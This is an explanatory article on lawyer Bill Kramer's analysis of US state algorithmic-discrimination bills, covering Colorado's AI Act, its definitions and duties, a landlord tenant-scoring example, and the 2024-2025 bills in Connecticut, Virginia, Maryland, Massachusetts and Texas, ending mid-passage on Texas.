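# Bill Kramer on the Colorado AI Act and algorithmic-discrimination bills

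## Who Bill Kramer is and how the bills work

Bill Kramer is a lawyer who follows AI bills in US state legislatures. He is vice president and counsel at MultiState, a firm that advises businesses and other organizations on state and local policy, and he launched MultiState.ai, its site on AI legislation. Much of the site's writing covers bills against discrimination by AI systems that help companies decide whom to hire, house, lend to or insure. Colorado passed the first such law in May 2024 but replaced it two years later with a lighter one. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reported that the original will therefore never take effect.

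Kramer has been at MultiState since 2011. He oversees its research services, advises clients on government affairs and manages coalitions and associations, according to the firm's biography of him, *Bill Kramer*. He has also served as deputy executive director of the Council of State Chambers, the association of state chambers of commerce, and has worked in the US Senate and the California State Assembly. He sits on the AI task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). The legislators who wrote the Colorado and Connecticut bills are also members, as he mentioned in MultiState's *States Grapple with Defining AI "Developers"* in July 2024, so he often writes about the work of fellow members.

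Kramer's employer, MultiState, sells organizations a bill-tracking service and offers to help them "maximize opportunities and mitigate threats" in state policy. His analysis accordingly tends to start with whether a bill applies to a company and what the company would have to do. He ended his July 2024 article by advising lobbyists to watch the definition of "developer" closely, so that their own organizations' uses of AI stay outside the new rules. His colleague Max Rieper similarly opened MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* (2025) with companies that need to know whether they count as deployers. Neither article covers how often the software discriminates. This approach is useful for working out whom a bill would bind, though a tenant or a job applicant would probably start with a different question.

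Rieper, the firm's director and counsel for technology and privacy policy, and Kim Miller, an associate general counsel, appear to write many of the site's other issues, based on the image labels in MultiState's index. Most of the 2026 issues have no such label, so their views can be attributed only to the firm.

### What the bills cover

Kramer was already calling some bills "comprehensive" in May 2024. In MultiState's *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he borrowed a scheme from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, that sorts AI rules by whether they target conduct (such as fraud, whatever tool is used), a particular use of AI (such as hiring), or the AI model itself. A comprehensive bill addressed more than one of these, and Connecticut's addressed all three. By January 2025, he had settled on the longer label in the title of MultiState's *The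 New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills*. He used it for bills that would require companies to check an AI tool for bias and disclose its use when the tool helps make an important decision about a consumer.

The reach of such a bill depends almost entirely on its definitions. Colorado's definitions are in the General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), generally known as the Colorado AI Act.

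Under the act, *algorithmic discrimination* occurred whenever a company's use of AI led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that put people at a disadvantage on a protected ground. The grounds included age, race, sex, disability, genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, took the word "unlawful" as a possible sign that the sponsor wanted to clarify existing civil-rights law without expanding it. They read the definition as covering both deliberate bias and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group. A company could still test its own system for bias, or use one to widen its applicant pool to increase diversity, without that counting as discrimination.

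A *consequential decision* was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight fields:

- education
- employment
- financial or lending services
- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

A *high-risk AI system* was one that made a consequential decision or was a *substantial factor* in making one. The definition of a substantial factor set a low bar. The factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome, and come from an AI system. The output did not have to actually change the result or outweigh the company's other considerations. Rieper compared this with a Maryland bill under which the output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, a much higher threshold. He also described a Massachusetts bill's test, whether the system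 would "materially influence" the decision, as lower than Colorado's. It is hard to see why, since an output can be capable of altering a decision without influencing it.

A *deployer* was anyone doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system. A *developer* was anyone doing business there who built an AI system or "intentionally and substantially" modified one. Rice and colleagues observed that state privacy laws usually exempt companies below some threshold of revenue or data, but these two definitions did not.

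Kramer devoted most of his July 2024 article to the modification clause, because companies often fine-tune a model they have bought by training it further on their own data. In Colorado, a company that deliberately changed a system became a developer if the change created any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. California's SB 1047, a bill on very large models that the governor later vetoed, used a computing threshold instead. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer only if it used 3×10^25 operations or more. Colorado also had an exception for systems that keep learning after their release, but it was considerably narrower than Kramer's summary suggests. He presents its conditions as alternatives, while the statute requires both. The deployer had to have planned for the change in its first impact assessment, and the technical documentation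 had to record it.

The main exemptions first covered systems intended for a narrow procedural task and systems that look for patterns in past decisions, provided the latter did not replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. Colorado's legislators then listed everyday technologies such as spreadsheets, calculators, databases, spell-checkers, spam filters, anti-virus software and video games, plus customer chatbots under a policy that forbids discriminatory or harmful content. The listed technologies were exempt only as long as they did not make a consequential decision or become a substantial factor in one, so the list would not have exempted a chatbot that ranks job applicants. Rieper presents the list as a plain exemption, without this condition, and says other states used it as a template. Rice and colleagues conceded that critics might call such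 a list redundant, but they thought the sponsor wanted clarity and the support of the companies concerned.

The act treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's own rules on insurance algorithms, and banks if their regulators examined them under AI rules at least as strict as the act. It did not cover systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved. In every case, the company had to prove that it qualified.

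### The three common features

Kramer found three requirements running through the bills: a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments, and notice to the consumer.

Kramer describes the duty of reasonable care as requiring deployers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Colorado imposed the duty on developers as well. It is milder than a flat ban on discriminatory systems, which a California bill of the same year contained. Rice and colleagues expected the attorney general to weigh a company's conduct against its circumstances and industry standards, and not to hold it liable for every bad result. The act also presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had followed the act's other requirements, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so people could not sue under it, but they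 kept any claims they had under other laws.

An impact assessment is the written evaluation behind that duty. In Colorado it had to cover the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, any known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them, performance measures, and monitoring after launch. The act did not prescribe a test for bias. There was a case for leaving the method open, since New York City's law on hiring tools requires specific audits and critics have called its metrics undeveloped or inappropriate. Civil-society advocates objected that companies would have too much room to declare their own systems fair. Their objection had merit, because a deployer that chooses its own measure can choose one it will pass. The attorney general could demand the assessment and evaluate it, but the public could not see it. Kramer's short list includes "drafting and publishing"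 these documents, but he goes on to explain that some bills only require a company to keep them on file. Colorado's act took that approach for the full assessment.

The third feature is notice that an AI system will be a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Kramer called transparency the "low-hanging fruit" of AI policy and pointed out that narrower laws, such as Utah's 2024 law, also require it. Colorado's act also required that people who received an unfavorable decision be given the reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal. Kramer's three features don't include these rights, which may have mattered more to those people than the notice.

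### A landlord and a tenant score

Rieper mentions landlords who use automated tenant scoring among the businesses that could be deployers. Suppose a company with 80 employees rents out apartments in Denver. It buys software, trained on past tenancies, that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their credit file, income and rental history. A leasing agent sees the score next to the application and decides whether to rent to the applicant.

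Renting or refusing to rent someone an apartment is a consequential decision because it is about housing. Asking for a larger deposit is also consequential because it changes the terms.

1. The score assists in making the decision, since the agent consults it.
2. It is capable of altering the outcome, because the agent might accept an applicant with a score of 75 and turn away the same applicant with a 45.
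3. An AI system generates it.

The software is therefore a high-risk system, the landlord is a deployer, and the software maker is a developer. This is true although a person makes the final decision, because the score would still be capable of altering the outcome even if the agent overruled it nine times out of ten.

Had the act taken effect, the landlord would have had to:

- use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination;
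- run a risk-management program that was reasonable for its size and in light of a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- complete an impact assessment, repeat it every year and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the software;
- check every year that the score was not discriminating;
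- describe on its website the high-risk systems it used, its handling of their risks and the information it collected;
- tell each applicant before the decision that the score would figure in it, with a plain description of the system and its purpose;
- give anyone it refused the main reasons, the part the score had played, and the type and source of the data, along with a chance to correct errors and an appeal, to a human being where technically feasible;
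- report to the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the score had discriminated.

As worded, the act would not have entitled an applicant moving from Kansas to the notice, because it defined "consumer" as a Colorado resident. A landlord with 12 employees could have skipped the risk program, the assessment, the yearly check and the website statement if it used the software as intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on to applicants any comparable assessment the software maker had supplied. The landlord's other duties would have remained.

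The software maker also had to take reasonable care against risks from the intended and contracted uses of its product. It had to give the landlord a summary of the types of training data, the score's known limits and discrimination risks, an account of how it had tested for them, instructions for use and monitoring, and anything else the landlord needed for the impact assessment, though it could withhold trade secrets. It had to list its high-risk systems on its website and explain there how it managed their risks. If its testing showed that the score had probably discriminated, or a landlord credibly reported that it had, the company had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

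If the software only checks each application for missing pages and lists them for the agent, instead of scoring applicants, it performs a narrow procedural task. The system is therefore not high-risk, and neither set of duties applies. If the software wrote to applicants itself, a separate rule would still have required disclosure that they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious.

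None of this depends on the size of the model behind the score. By contrast, California's law on "frontier" models requires transparency and safety reporting from the largest developers, according to MultiState. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reported that Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that follows the California and New York pattern. Laws of this kind do not target a landlord who uses a tenant score.

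## The working group, Connecticut's first bill and Colorado's law, 2023 to 2024

Colorado borrowed heavily from Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, a bill by Sen. James Maroney that never became law. In a January 2025 article for MultiState, Kramer traced the whole family of algorithmic-discrimination bills back to it. According to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, Maroney and the Colorado sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had got to know each other while working on data privacy. Both then helped steer a group of legislators from around the country who swapped ideas for AI bills and worked on common definitions.

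Some of the shared wording predates the working group. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) found in *U.S. State AI Legislation* that state legislators generally took their definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, and the phrase "legal or similarly significant" effects from the European Union's data protection regulation. Several state privacy laws already used that phrase. Two bills can therefore match on these points even if neither sponsor read the other's draft.

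### The working group

Accounts differ on when the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group began. Pluribus News reported that it brought together dozens of legislators in the fall of 2023, while members later wrote that they had been working together since 2022, perhaps counting earlier informal contacts. Maroney was its main organizer. When Colorado's governor signed the act in May 2024, Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* put the group at about 30 lawmakers. By October, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) counted more than 200, from more than 45 states. Most members therefore seem to have joined after Colorado's act was written.

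The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works with companies and policymakers, convened and administered the group. Maroney led an eleven-member steering committee that chose the topics. It had seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency. Its members included Rodriguez, Rep. Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Del. Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. The group alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed ones for lawmakers and their staff, according to the forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Participants agreed not to disclose who had said what, so outsiders cannot tell which clauses came out of the meetings.

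In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They expected little from Congress and agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that important systems need human oversight. They planned to release draft model legislation by the beginning of January and collect feedback in online sessions. They added that a model bill by particular members "does not imply endorsement by any other member of the group".

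Fewer than a third of the group's members signed even the general letter, although nine of the ten legislators on the steering committee did. Matching clauses in two states are good evidence of a common draft but very little evidence of what the other 200 lawmakers think of it. Wording could also spread through simple copying. Alisa Lauer, chief of staff to New Mexico's House majority leader, Gail Chasey, compiled an overview of Colorado's act that copied out its list of consequential decisions. Chasey signed the letter.

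Opponents of state AI laws attacked the forum, the group's convener, in early 2025. Judging by the reply from its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, they accused it of partisanship, importing European-style regulation and running the group on government grants. Polonetsky answered that over 90 percent of the forum's funding came from the private sector, that the grants paid for other work, and that lawmakers set the agenda. He wrote that the forum had played no part in Capriglione's Texas bill, which a conservative think tank had helped craft. In the same statement, he announced that the forum would withdraw from the group to protect its reputation for neutrality.

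His answer about the money is specific, but the claim of neutrality is weaker. In April 2024 the forum had published *Setting the Stage*, in which Tatiana Rice, its deputy director for US legislation, called SB 2 "groundbreaking" and looked forward to refining it with Maroney. Praising a bill is very different from writing it, but a strictly neutral convener would probably not have praised a bill by the working group's chairman.

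### Connecticut stops, Colorado goes ahead

Maroney released the text of his very large bill in February 2024, after months of work by a state task force. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Vision* described its rules for high-risk systems, separate duties for developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), bans on certain deepfakes, worker training, a computing cluster for researchers and small businesses, and an advisory council.

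The state Senate passed a slimmed-down version on April 24, on a party-line vote. The bill went onto the House calendar the next day, the last action listed in BillSponsor's *Connecticut Senate Bill 2* (2024). The House never voted on it. Gov. Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, feared the bill would stifle innovation and put Connecticut at a competitive disadvantage, and threatened a veto.

Rodriguez now had to drop his bill or have Colorado go first without Connecticut. The Sum & Substance reported in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* that Gov. Jared Polis's administration wanted him to turn the bill into a task force. He kept pursuing the bill, which passed the Colorado House 41 to 22, with about six Democrats against it, and the Senate 28 to 7. It cleared the legislature on May 8, the last day of the session and one day after Connecticut's bill died.

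The two senators' bills differed by a word in their definitions of algorithmic discrimination, although The Sum & Substance described the bills as identical. Connecticut's covered "unjustified" differential treatment or impact, while Colorado's covered "unlawful" treatment or impact. That difference could have decided cases. If a tool gave older applicants lower scores in a field where existing law permits distinctions by age, a company could have answered under Colorado's definition that no law forbade the pattern, but under Connecticut's it might still have had to show a good reason for it.

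Maroney's February text applied to systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, a term California legislators had used in 2023 without defining it. The Connecticut Senate changed this to "substantial factor", and Colorado adopted the new wording. Rice and colleagues place it in the middle of the range, between "controlling" and merely "facilitating" a decision. Companies worried that a low threshold would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools, while civil-rights groups worried that a high one would let employers avoid the law by having a person rubber-stamp the computer's choice. Neither side was happy with the compromise. Colorado defined the term broadly, which in practice brought the threshold closer to the low end of the range.

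### Duties, rights and enforcement

Under Colorado's act, developers mainly had to supply information, while deployers had to manage the risk and deal with the people affected. Rice and colleagues compared this with privacy law, which puts heavier duties on the company that decides how to use personal data than on a contractor that processes it.

Developers had 90 days after a substantial change to update their public list of high-risk systems. Rice and colleagues noted that developers' duty to report discrimination to the attorney general went further than SB 2. However, the version of SB 2 that Maroney introduced in February had also called for such reports. Software companies objected that they cannot easily see what happens inside a customer's business. It was also unclear how a developer should tell one biased result from a pattern worth reporting.

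The legislature tried to limit the paperwork for deployers. A deployer could use one risk program for several systems and one assessment for a set of comparable systems. An assessment written for another law also counted if its scope and effect were reasonably similar.

The notice to consumers had to include contact details and, where it applied, a reminder that the Colorado Privacy Act let the person opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of personal data. When someone appealed an unfavorable decision, the deployer could skip human review if it was technically infeasible or not in the person's interest, for instance because delay might endanger a life. A deployer that withheld a trade secret had to tell the consumer that it had done so and on what basis. Civil-society groups still saw the trade-secret exception as a loophole.

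Besides the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, companies that had broken the rules could raise an affirmative defense against the attorney general. A company had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through feedback, internal review or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and that it followed the NIST framework or another recognized one.

A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general could write rules on notices, assessments, risk programs and both protections. Much of the law's practical burden was therefore still undecided when Polis signed it.

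It was also unclear how the act would interact with older civil-rights law. Rice and colleagues asked whether the state could bring two claims over the same conduct, and whether a person could use a company's disclosures in their own suit. They also asked whether a company sued under civil-rights law could cite its compliance with the AI act as a defense. The last question was the most serious for rejected applicants, because if courts had accepted that defense, a law meant to add protection could have weakened a claim they already had.

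### Polis's reservations and the objections

Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". In his letter to legislators, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers, and warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. He preferred federal rules and hoped that Colorado's law would advance a national conversation. He wanted the legislature to improve the act considerably before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

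He also asked legislators to reconsider the act's coverage of disparate impact and to focus on intentional discrimination. That would have removed a large part of the act's purpose, because a scoring model has no intentions, and a company can buy a model in good faith and still find that it rejects one group far more often than another. Rice and colleagues pointed out that federal regulators, data scientists and civil-rights advocates had argued for keeping disparate impact in the act.

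Business groups shared most of Polis's worries. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) listed the Consumer Technology Association among those that had urged him to reject the bill. A week after the signing, a coalition of trade groups told him in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of its concerns unaddressed. The coalition predicted harm to "Colorado businesses large and small" and to AI startups. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, another industry group, feared that Colorado would become an island of regulation if Congress did nothing. Workday, which sells human-resources software, instead congratulated Polis and hoped other states would align with Colorado, which would suit a company that sells the same product everywhere.

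The startups had a stronger complaint than the small employers did. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees was exempt from the heaviest duties if it met the act's conditions, but developers had no such exemption. A five-person company selling a hiring tool would have needed the same documentation as Workday. The deployer exemption did not cover notices and appeals, although MultiState's *Employment & AI* lists them among the duties from which companies with under 50 employees are exempt.

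Consumer advocates thought the act was too weak. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called it a step in the right direction that would need aggressive enforcement. According to a summary by NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants, advocates including Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology considered it inadequate because companies could assess their own hiring tools without an independent auditor. Colorado's attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. The exemption for small deployers was also open to criticism. Maroney had defended the version in SB 2, arguing that small businesses often buy ready-made tools and have few resources. But the Federal Trade Commission had acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 for using ready-made systems without adequate testing or monitoring, so a ready-made tool is not necessarily safe.

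### Kramer's articles of 2024

MultiState first tried to classify these bills in *The Three Phases of State AI Regulation*, published around March 1, 2024. The article is unsigned, so its argument can be credited only to the firm. It describes a progression from bills that set up studies, which made up most of the 150 introduced in 2023, to narrow bills on problems such as deepfakes, and then to comprehensive ones. MultiState counted only 15 comprehensive bills among more than 500, and distinguished them by their attempt to anticipate harm before a scandal forced lawmakers to act. It also suggested that state frameworks might prompt a federal response, a hope Polis expressed in May.

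By late May, the Colorado act was law. In "Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence", Kramer discussed its duties for developers under model-level regulation, alongside California's SB 1047. The act fits that category poorly. Under the definition Kramer had borrowed from Dean Ball, model-level rules create formal oversight and approval for the most advanced models. Colorado required no approval, and its developers' duties depended on what a system would decide, regardless of the model's size. Kramer did acknowledge that the act did not create a new agency. The act is easier to understand as regulation of particular uses that also binds developers.

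His June article, *What States Have Learned from NYC's AI Hiring Law*, contains the most useful evidence of the four. New York City required employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of their hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law took effect in July 2023, and the city received no complaints in the first six months. Kramer blamed the law's scope, since it applied only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and most employers can say that a person is still involved. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers that found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These figures are consistent with Kramer's explanation but don't prove it, because an outside observer can't tell an employer the law doesn't cover from one that is ignoring it, and applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to complain.

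Kramer concluded that state legislators would try to write laws that companies could not ignore in this way. Colorado's test was one such attempt, since companies could not avoid it by adding a human sign-off. Its broad reach also gave businesses a reason to want changes, and Kramer noted in the same issue that Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser were already planning some.

In "States Grapple with Defining AI 'Developers'", from July, Kramer turned from AI tools to the companies that adapt them, including by fine-tuning. He wrote that nearly all of the roughly 700 AI bills that year dealt with using AI, and that Colorado's was the only one aimed at model developers to have become law. He warned that Colorado's definition of a developer might not last, because most observers expected significant amendments before 2026. He had also heard that Capriglione would soon present a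 Texas bill, which could start from the Colorado and Connecticut texts but with a "lighter regulatory touch".

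## The 2025 bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

By January 17, 2025, Kramer had found 11 new algorithmic-discrimination bills in seven states: Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Mexico, New York, Texas and Virginia. He had heard that Georgia and Florida would be next. Members of Maroney's working group planned to introduce bills in at least a dozen states that year. Kramer's article for MultiState that week set out what he thought companies should worry about.

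Kramer's first worry was the breadth of such laws. He read Colorado's list of consequential decisions as covering "essentially any major industry that deals with consumers", and expected companies to struggle to tell which customer interactions would trigger the law. Small businesses had raised the same concern at a Colorado task force hearing. His reading is slightly too strong, since a shoe shop that uses AI to recommend sandals is outside all eight of Colorado's fields. But the act would have applied to the shop if it used software to screen job applicants.

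He also warned that impact assessments could mean "mountains of paperwork", though he acknowledged that the bills varied in how often they required assessments and how detailed these had to be. He was more positive about consumer notices, which he considered an easy first step and a foundation for later rules. He wrote that legislators could also deal with one problem at a time, as some were doing with AI in the rental industry. Most of the bills left enforcement to the attorney general, but Hawaii's would have let people sue for up to $10,000 per violation, plus punitive damages.

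Kramer ended by predicting a "decent chance" that at least one of the bills would become law and take effect soon.

### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's bill, Del. Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094, moved first because the legislature was due to adjourn on February 22. Kramer was tracking 17 such bills in 10 states by early February, and he covered Virginia's in MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025). It had the three features he had found in the other bills, and it also had a rebuttable presumption and a required risk-management program like Colorado's.

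The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), was easier on companies than Colorado's act in several ways:

- Deployers had to assess a system before first using it and before a significant update, but not every year.
- People were entitled to reasons, corrections and an appeal only if the decision rested on personal data they had not supplied themselves.
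- Companies did not have to report discrimination to the attorney general.
- The bill exempted regulated insurers and many uses of AI in health care, and treated banks as compliant if their regulators had issued rules or guidance on high-risk AI.
- The penalty was at most $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one, compared with up to $20,000 in Colorado.

Virginia's list of consequential decisions left out essential government services but added parole, probation, pardons and marital status. Rieper later cited the additions as an example of bills that went further than Colorado. The additions would have done very little, because governments make those decisions and the bill's definition of a "person" excluded governments. Protection for job applicants was also uncertain, because the list included access to employment but the bill's definition of a consumer excluded anyone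 acting in an employment context.

The most important difference was in the test for a substantial factor. Virginia's bill required the AI output to be the "principal basis" for the decision as well as capable of altering it. It defined a principal basis as output used without human review or involvement "or" meaningful consideration by a human. The bill would therefore not have covered a landlord like the one in Denver, as long as the leasing agent gave each application real thought. If the agent approved whatever the software recommended, coverage would have depended on whether a court read "or" to mean that both kinds of human involvement had to be missing or only one.

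This was much the same loophole as in New York City's hiring law, which Kramer had expected legislators to close. He does not discuss the test in his February summary, which he wrote before the Senate revised the bill.

An early version of HB 2094 also covered integrators, such as, in Rieper's example, a human-resources software company that builds another firm's résumé-scoring model into its own product. After legislators dropped the integrator provisions, such a company could have argued that it was neither a developer, because it had not modified the model, nor a deployer, because it was not hiring anyone.

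Virginia's House passed the bill 51 to 47 on February 4, and the Senate passed a revised version 21 to 19 on February 19, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). The House accepted the changes the next day, 52 to 46. After the first vote, Kramer said "the big political question" was whether Gov. Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, would sign a bill advanced by slim Democratic majorities. Youngkin had spoken of AI's "inherent risks" when he set up a task force, but had never publicly supported regulation this extensive.

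He vetoed the bill on March 24. In his message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that Virginia already had laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel, and that a rigid framework would not suit a fast-moving industry. He expected the burden to fall hardest on startups and small firms without large legal departments, and feared the bill would hurt jobs and investment. The House sustained the veto on April 2.

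Youngkin had a point about small firms, because HB 2094 lacked even the limited exemption that Colorado gave to deployers with fewer than 50 employees. His argument from existing law was weaker. The bill covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful, but it mainly added a duty to look for discrimination before and during a system's use, which a ban on discrimination does not by itself create.

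### Objections from both sides

Industry groups made much the same case as the governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto on February 19, before the House had taken its final vote. It wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws first and complained that nobody had properly analyzed the effect on small businesses. Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, said it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who signs off on its output. This does make it hard to assign blame, but it is also a reason to require records from both the developer and the deployer.

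Business was not united. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a Senate committee that they supported the amended bill.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed the veto for the opposite reason, that the bill was too weak. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill "almost meaningless in practice" because of its loopholes and exemptions. According to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports also thought many companies could have evaded it, and told legislators to aim higher. Maldonado described her work as balancing "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed", and said she was prepared to reintroduce the bill.

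The two complaints are compatible, since the bill could have been costly for some companies and still weak as protection. A cautious company might have paid lawyers to document every tool it owned, while a less cautious one kept a person in the process and said the law didn't apply to it. Levi and Ridgway (2025), in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions About the Future*, reported a similar criticism, that the bill would have produced a lot of documentation with little practical effect. They also thought the veto might show that AI regulation was becoming more partisan, especially where it dealt with discrimination.

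EPIC's argument about the human-review test is persuasive. It is less clear that having no law was better than passing this bill, because the bill would at least have covered fully automated rejections by landlords and lenders outside the exemptions.

### Connecticut's second SB 2

Maroney filed a placeholder in January 2025 and released his full bill, again numbered SB 2, in February. This time he modeled it on Colorado's act and promised to stay as close to that act as possible. His 2024 bill had referred to "unjustified" treatment or impact, and the new one used Colorado's word, "unlawful." Gov. Lamont was already doubtful in January, when he told reporters that he did not want a young programmer to decide it was safer to work in Georgia than in Connecticut. That same week, Kramer was expecting a similar bill in Georgia.

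MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025) highlights the bill's new test for a substantial factor, which required an output that "alters the outcome" of a decision. MultiState expected this to cover fewer tools than Colorado's test. The change would also have made the law harder to apply. The landlord had to give notice before the decision, but knowing whether a tenant score altered that decision requires working out what the agent would have done without the score.

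The April 9 committee version of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) complicated the test further. It counted any output about a consumer that a company used as "a basis" for its decision, which sounds as broad as Colorado's wording. But it excluded output if a person had taken part in the data processing behind it, had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result. This exclusion is narrower than Rieper's summary, which described it as applying to decisions with an opportunity for human oversight. A leasing agent who reads a finished score has reviewed the decision but took no part in producing it, so the exclusion might not have helped the landlord.

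Connecticut's bill kept the category of integrators, which Virginia's had dropped. Integrators had to use reasonable care, describe their high-risk products on their websites and sign a contract with the developer that settled who would supply the documentation. This would have closed the gap in Virginia's bill. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, also had to give deployers the information they needed for an impact assessment, as far as feasible. Models used only internally and many open-source models with public parameters were exempt.

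Other changes favored companies. A deployer of any size could skip the risk program, the assessment and the website statement if the developer agreed by contract to take on those duties and the deployer met further conditions on use, training data and disclosure. Companies had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers. Rejected applicants could appeal only if the decision was based on inaccurate data. This excluded the typical case of algorithmic discrimination, in which the applicant's data is accurate but the model's use of it is unfair.

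The governor thought even this version went too far. On May 14, hours before the Senate voted, Maroney removed the two main sections on algorithmic discrimination. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* reported that earlier that day he had offered to reward companies for preventing discrimination instead of requiring them to, but that version was also dropped. In MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025), Rieper wrote that the Senate had cut every duty on developers and integrators, as well as the deployers' duties to use reasonable care, write impact assessments and publish statements about their systems. The bill still required deployers to tell people when they were dealing with AI, explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal with human review. The Senate added an online AI academy, an AI safety institute and help for small businesses.

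What remained of the bill was close to the transparency that Kramer had called an easy first step, but it failed. CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, objected in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that the amendment had also removed most exemptions, so nearly every business would have to disclose its use of AI to consumers. Lamont feared a "patchwork quilt" of state rules, with Connecticut's among the strictest. House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call a vote after Lamont threatened a veto, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. Maroney blamed himself for not building a bigger coalition. He got a different bill through the legislature in 2026.

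### Five versions of the decision test

Small differences in wording determined which tools these bills would cover. The table adds Virginia's final text to the versions from Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland and Massachusetts.

| Bill | Required link between the AI output and the decision |
|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Assists in making the decision *and* is capable of altering the outcome |
| Connecticut SB 2 (April 2025) | Alters the outcome, including output used as "a basis" for the decision; excludes some output that a person helped produce |
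| Maryland SB 936 (as introduced) | Is the "principal basis" for the decision *or* is capable of altering the outcome |
| Massachusetts HD 396 | The system "materially influence[s]" the decision |
| Virginia HB 2094 (final) | Is the "principal basis" for the decision *and* is capable of altering the outcome |

Maryland and Virginia defined "principal basis" the same way, but Maryland's test was far easier to meet because it offered an alternative. The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025) would have covered an output that was either a principal basis or merely capable of altering the outcome, and the second threshold is about as low as Colorado's. Rieper's view that Maryland set a much higher threshold than Colorado is based only on the "principal basis" half of the test, and fits Virginia better.

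Maryland's bill shared another weakness with Virginia's. Under both, a system was high-risk only if someone had "specifically intended" it to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. Consumer Reports' *SB 936 Favorable With Ammendments* (2025) pointed out that a developer could avoid the law by marketing its tool as "assisting" with decisions, or by writing in the manual that a human must supervise it. EPIC (2025) traced the problem to the Virginia bill on which Maryland had based its own. It supported SB 936 once the sponsor, Sen. Katie Fry Hester, proposed amendments.

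The Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 396* (2025) had the shortest test. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination also left out the word "unlawful", so a company might have had to answer for a difference between groups that no other law prohibited.

### Texas drops the high-risk model

Capriglione, a Republican, wanted to give other conservative states a model of their own. His first bill, HB 1709, would still have been one of the broadest in the country. It would have required reasonable care, yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers, and regulated developers, deployers and also "distributors" who sold AI systems. Its definition of consequential decisions included those about transportation and household utilities. It would also have banned companies and governments from social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or characteristics, and created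 an AI council that could make rules.

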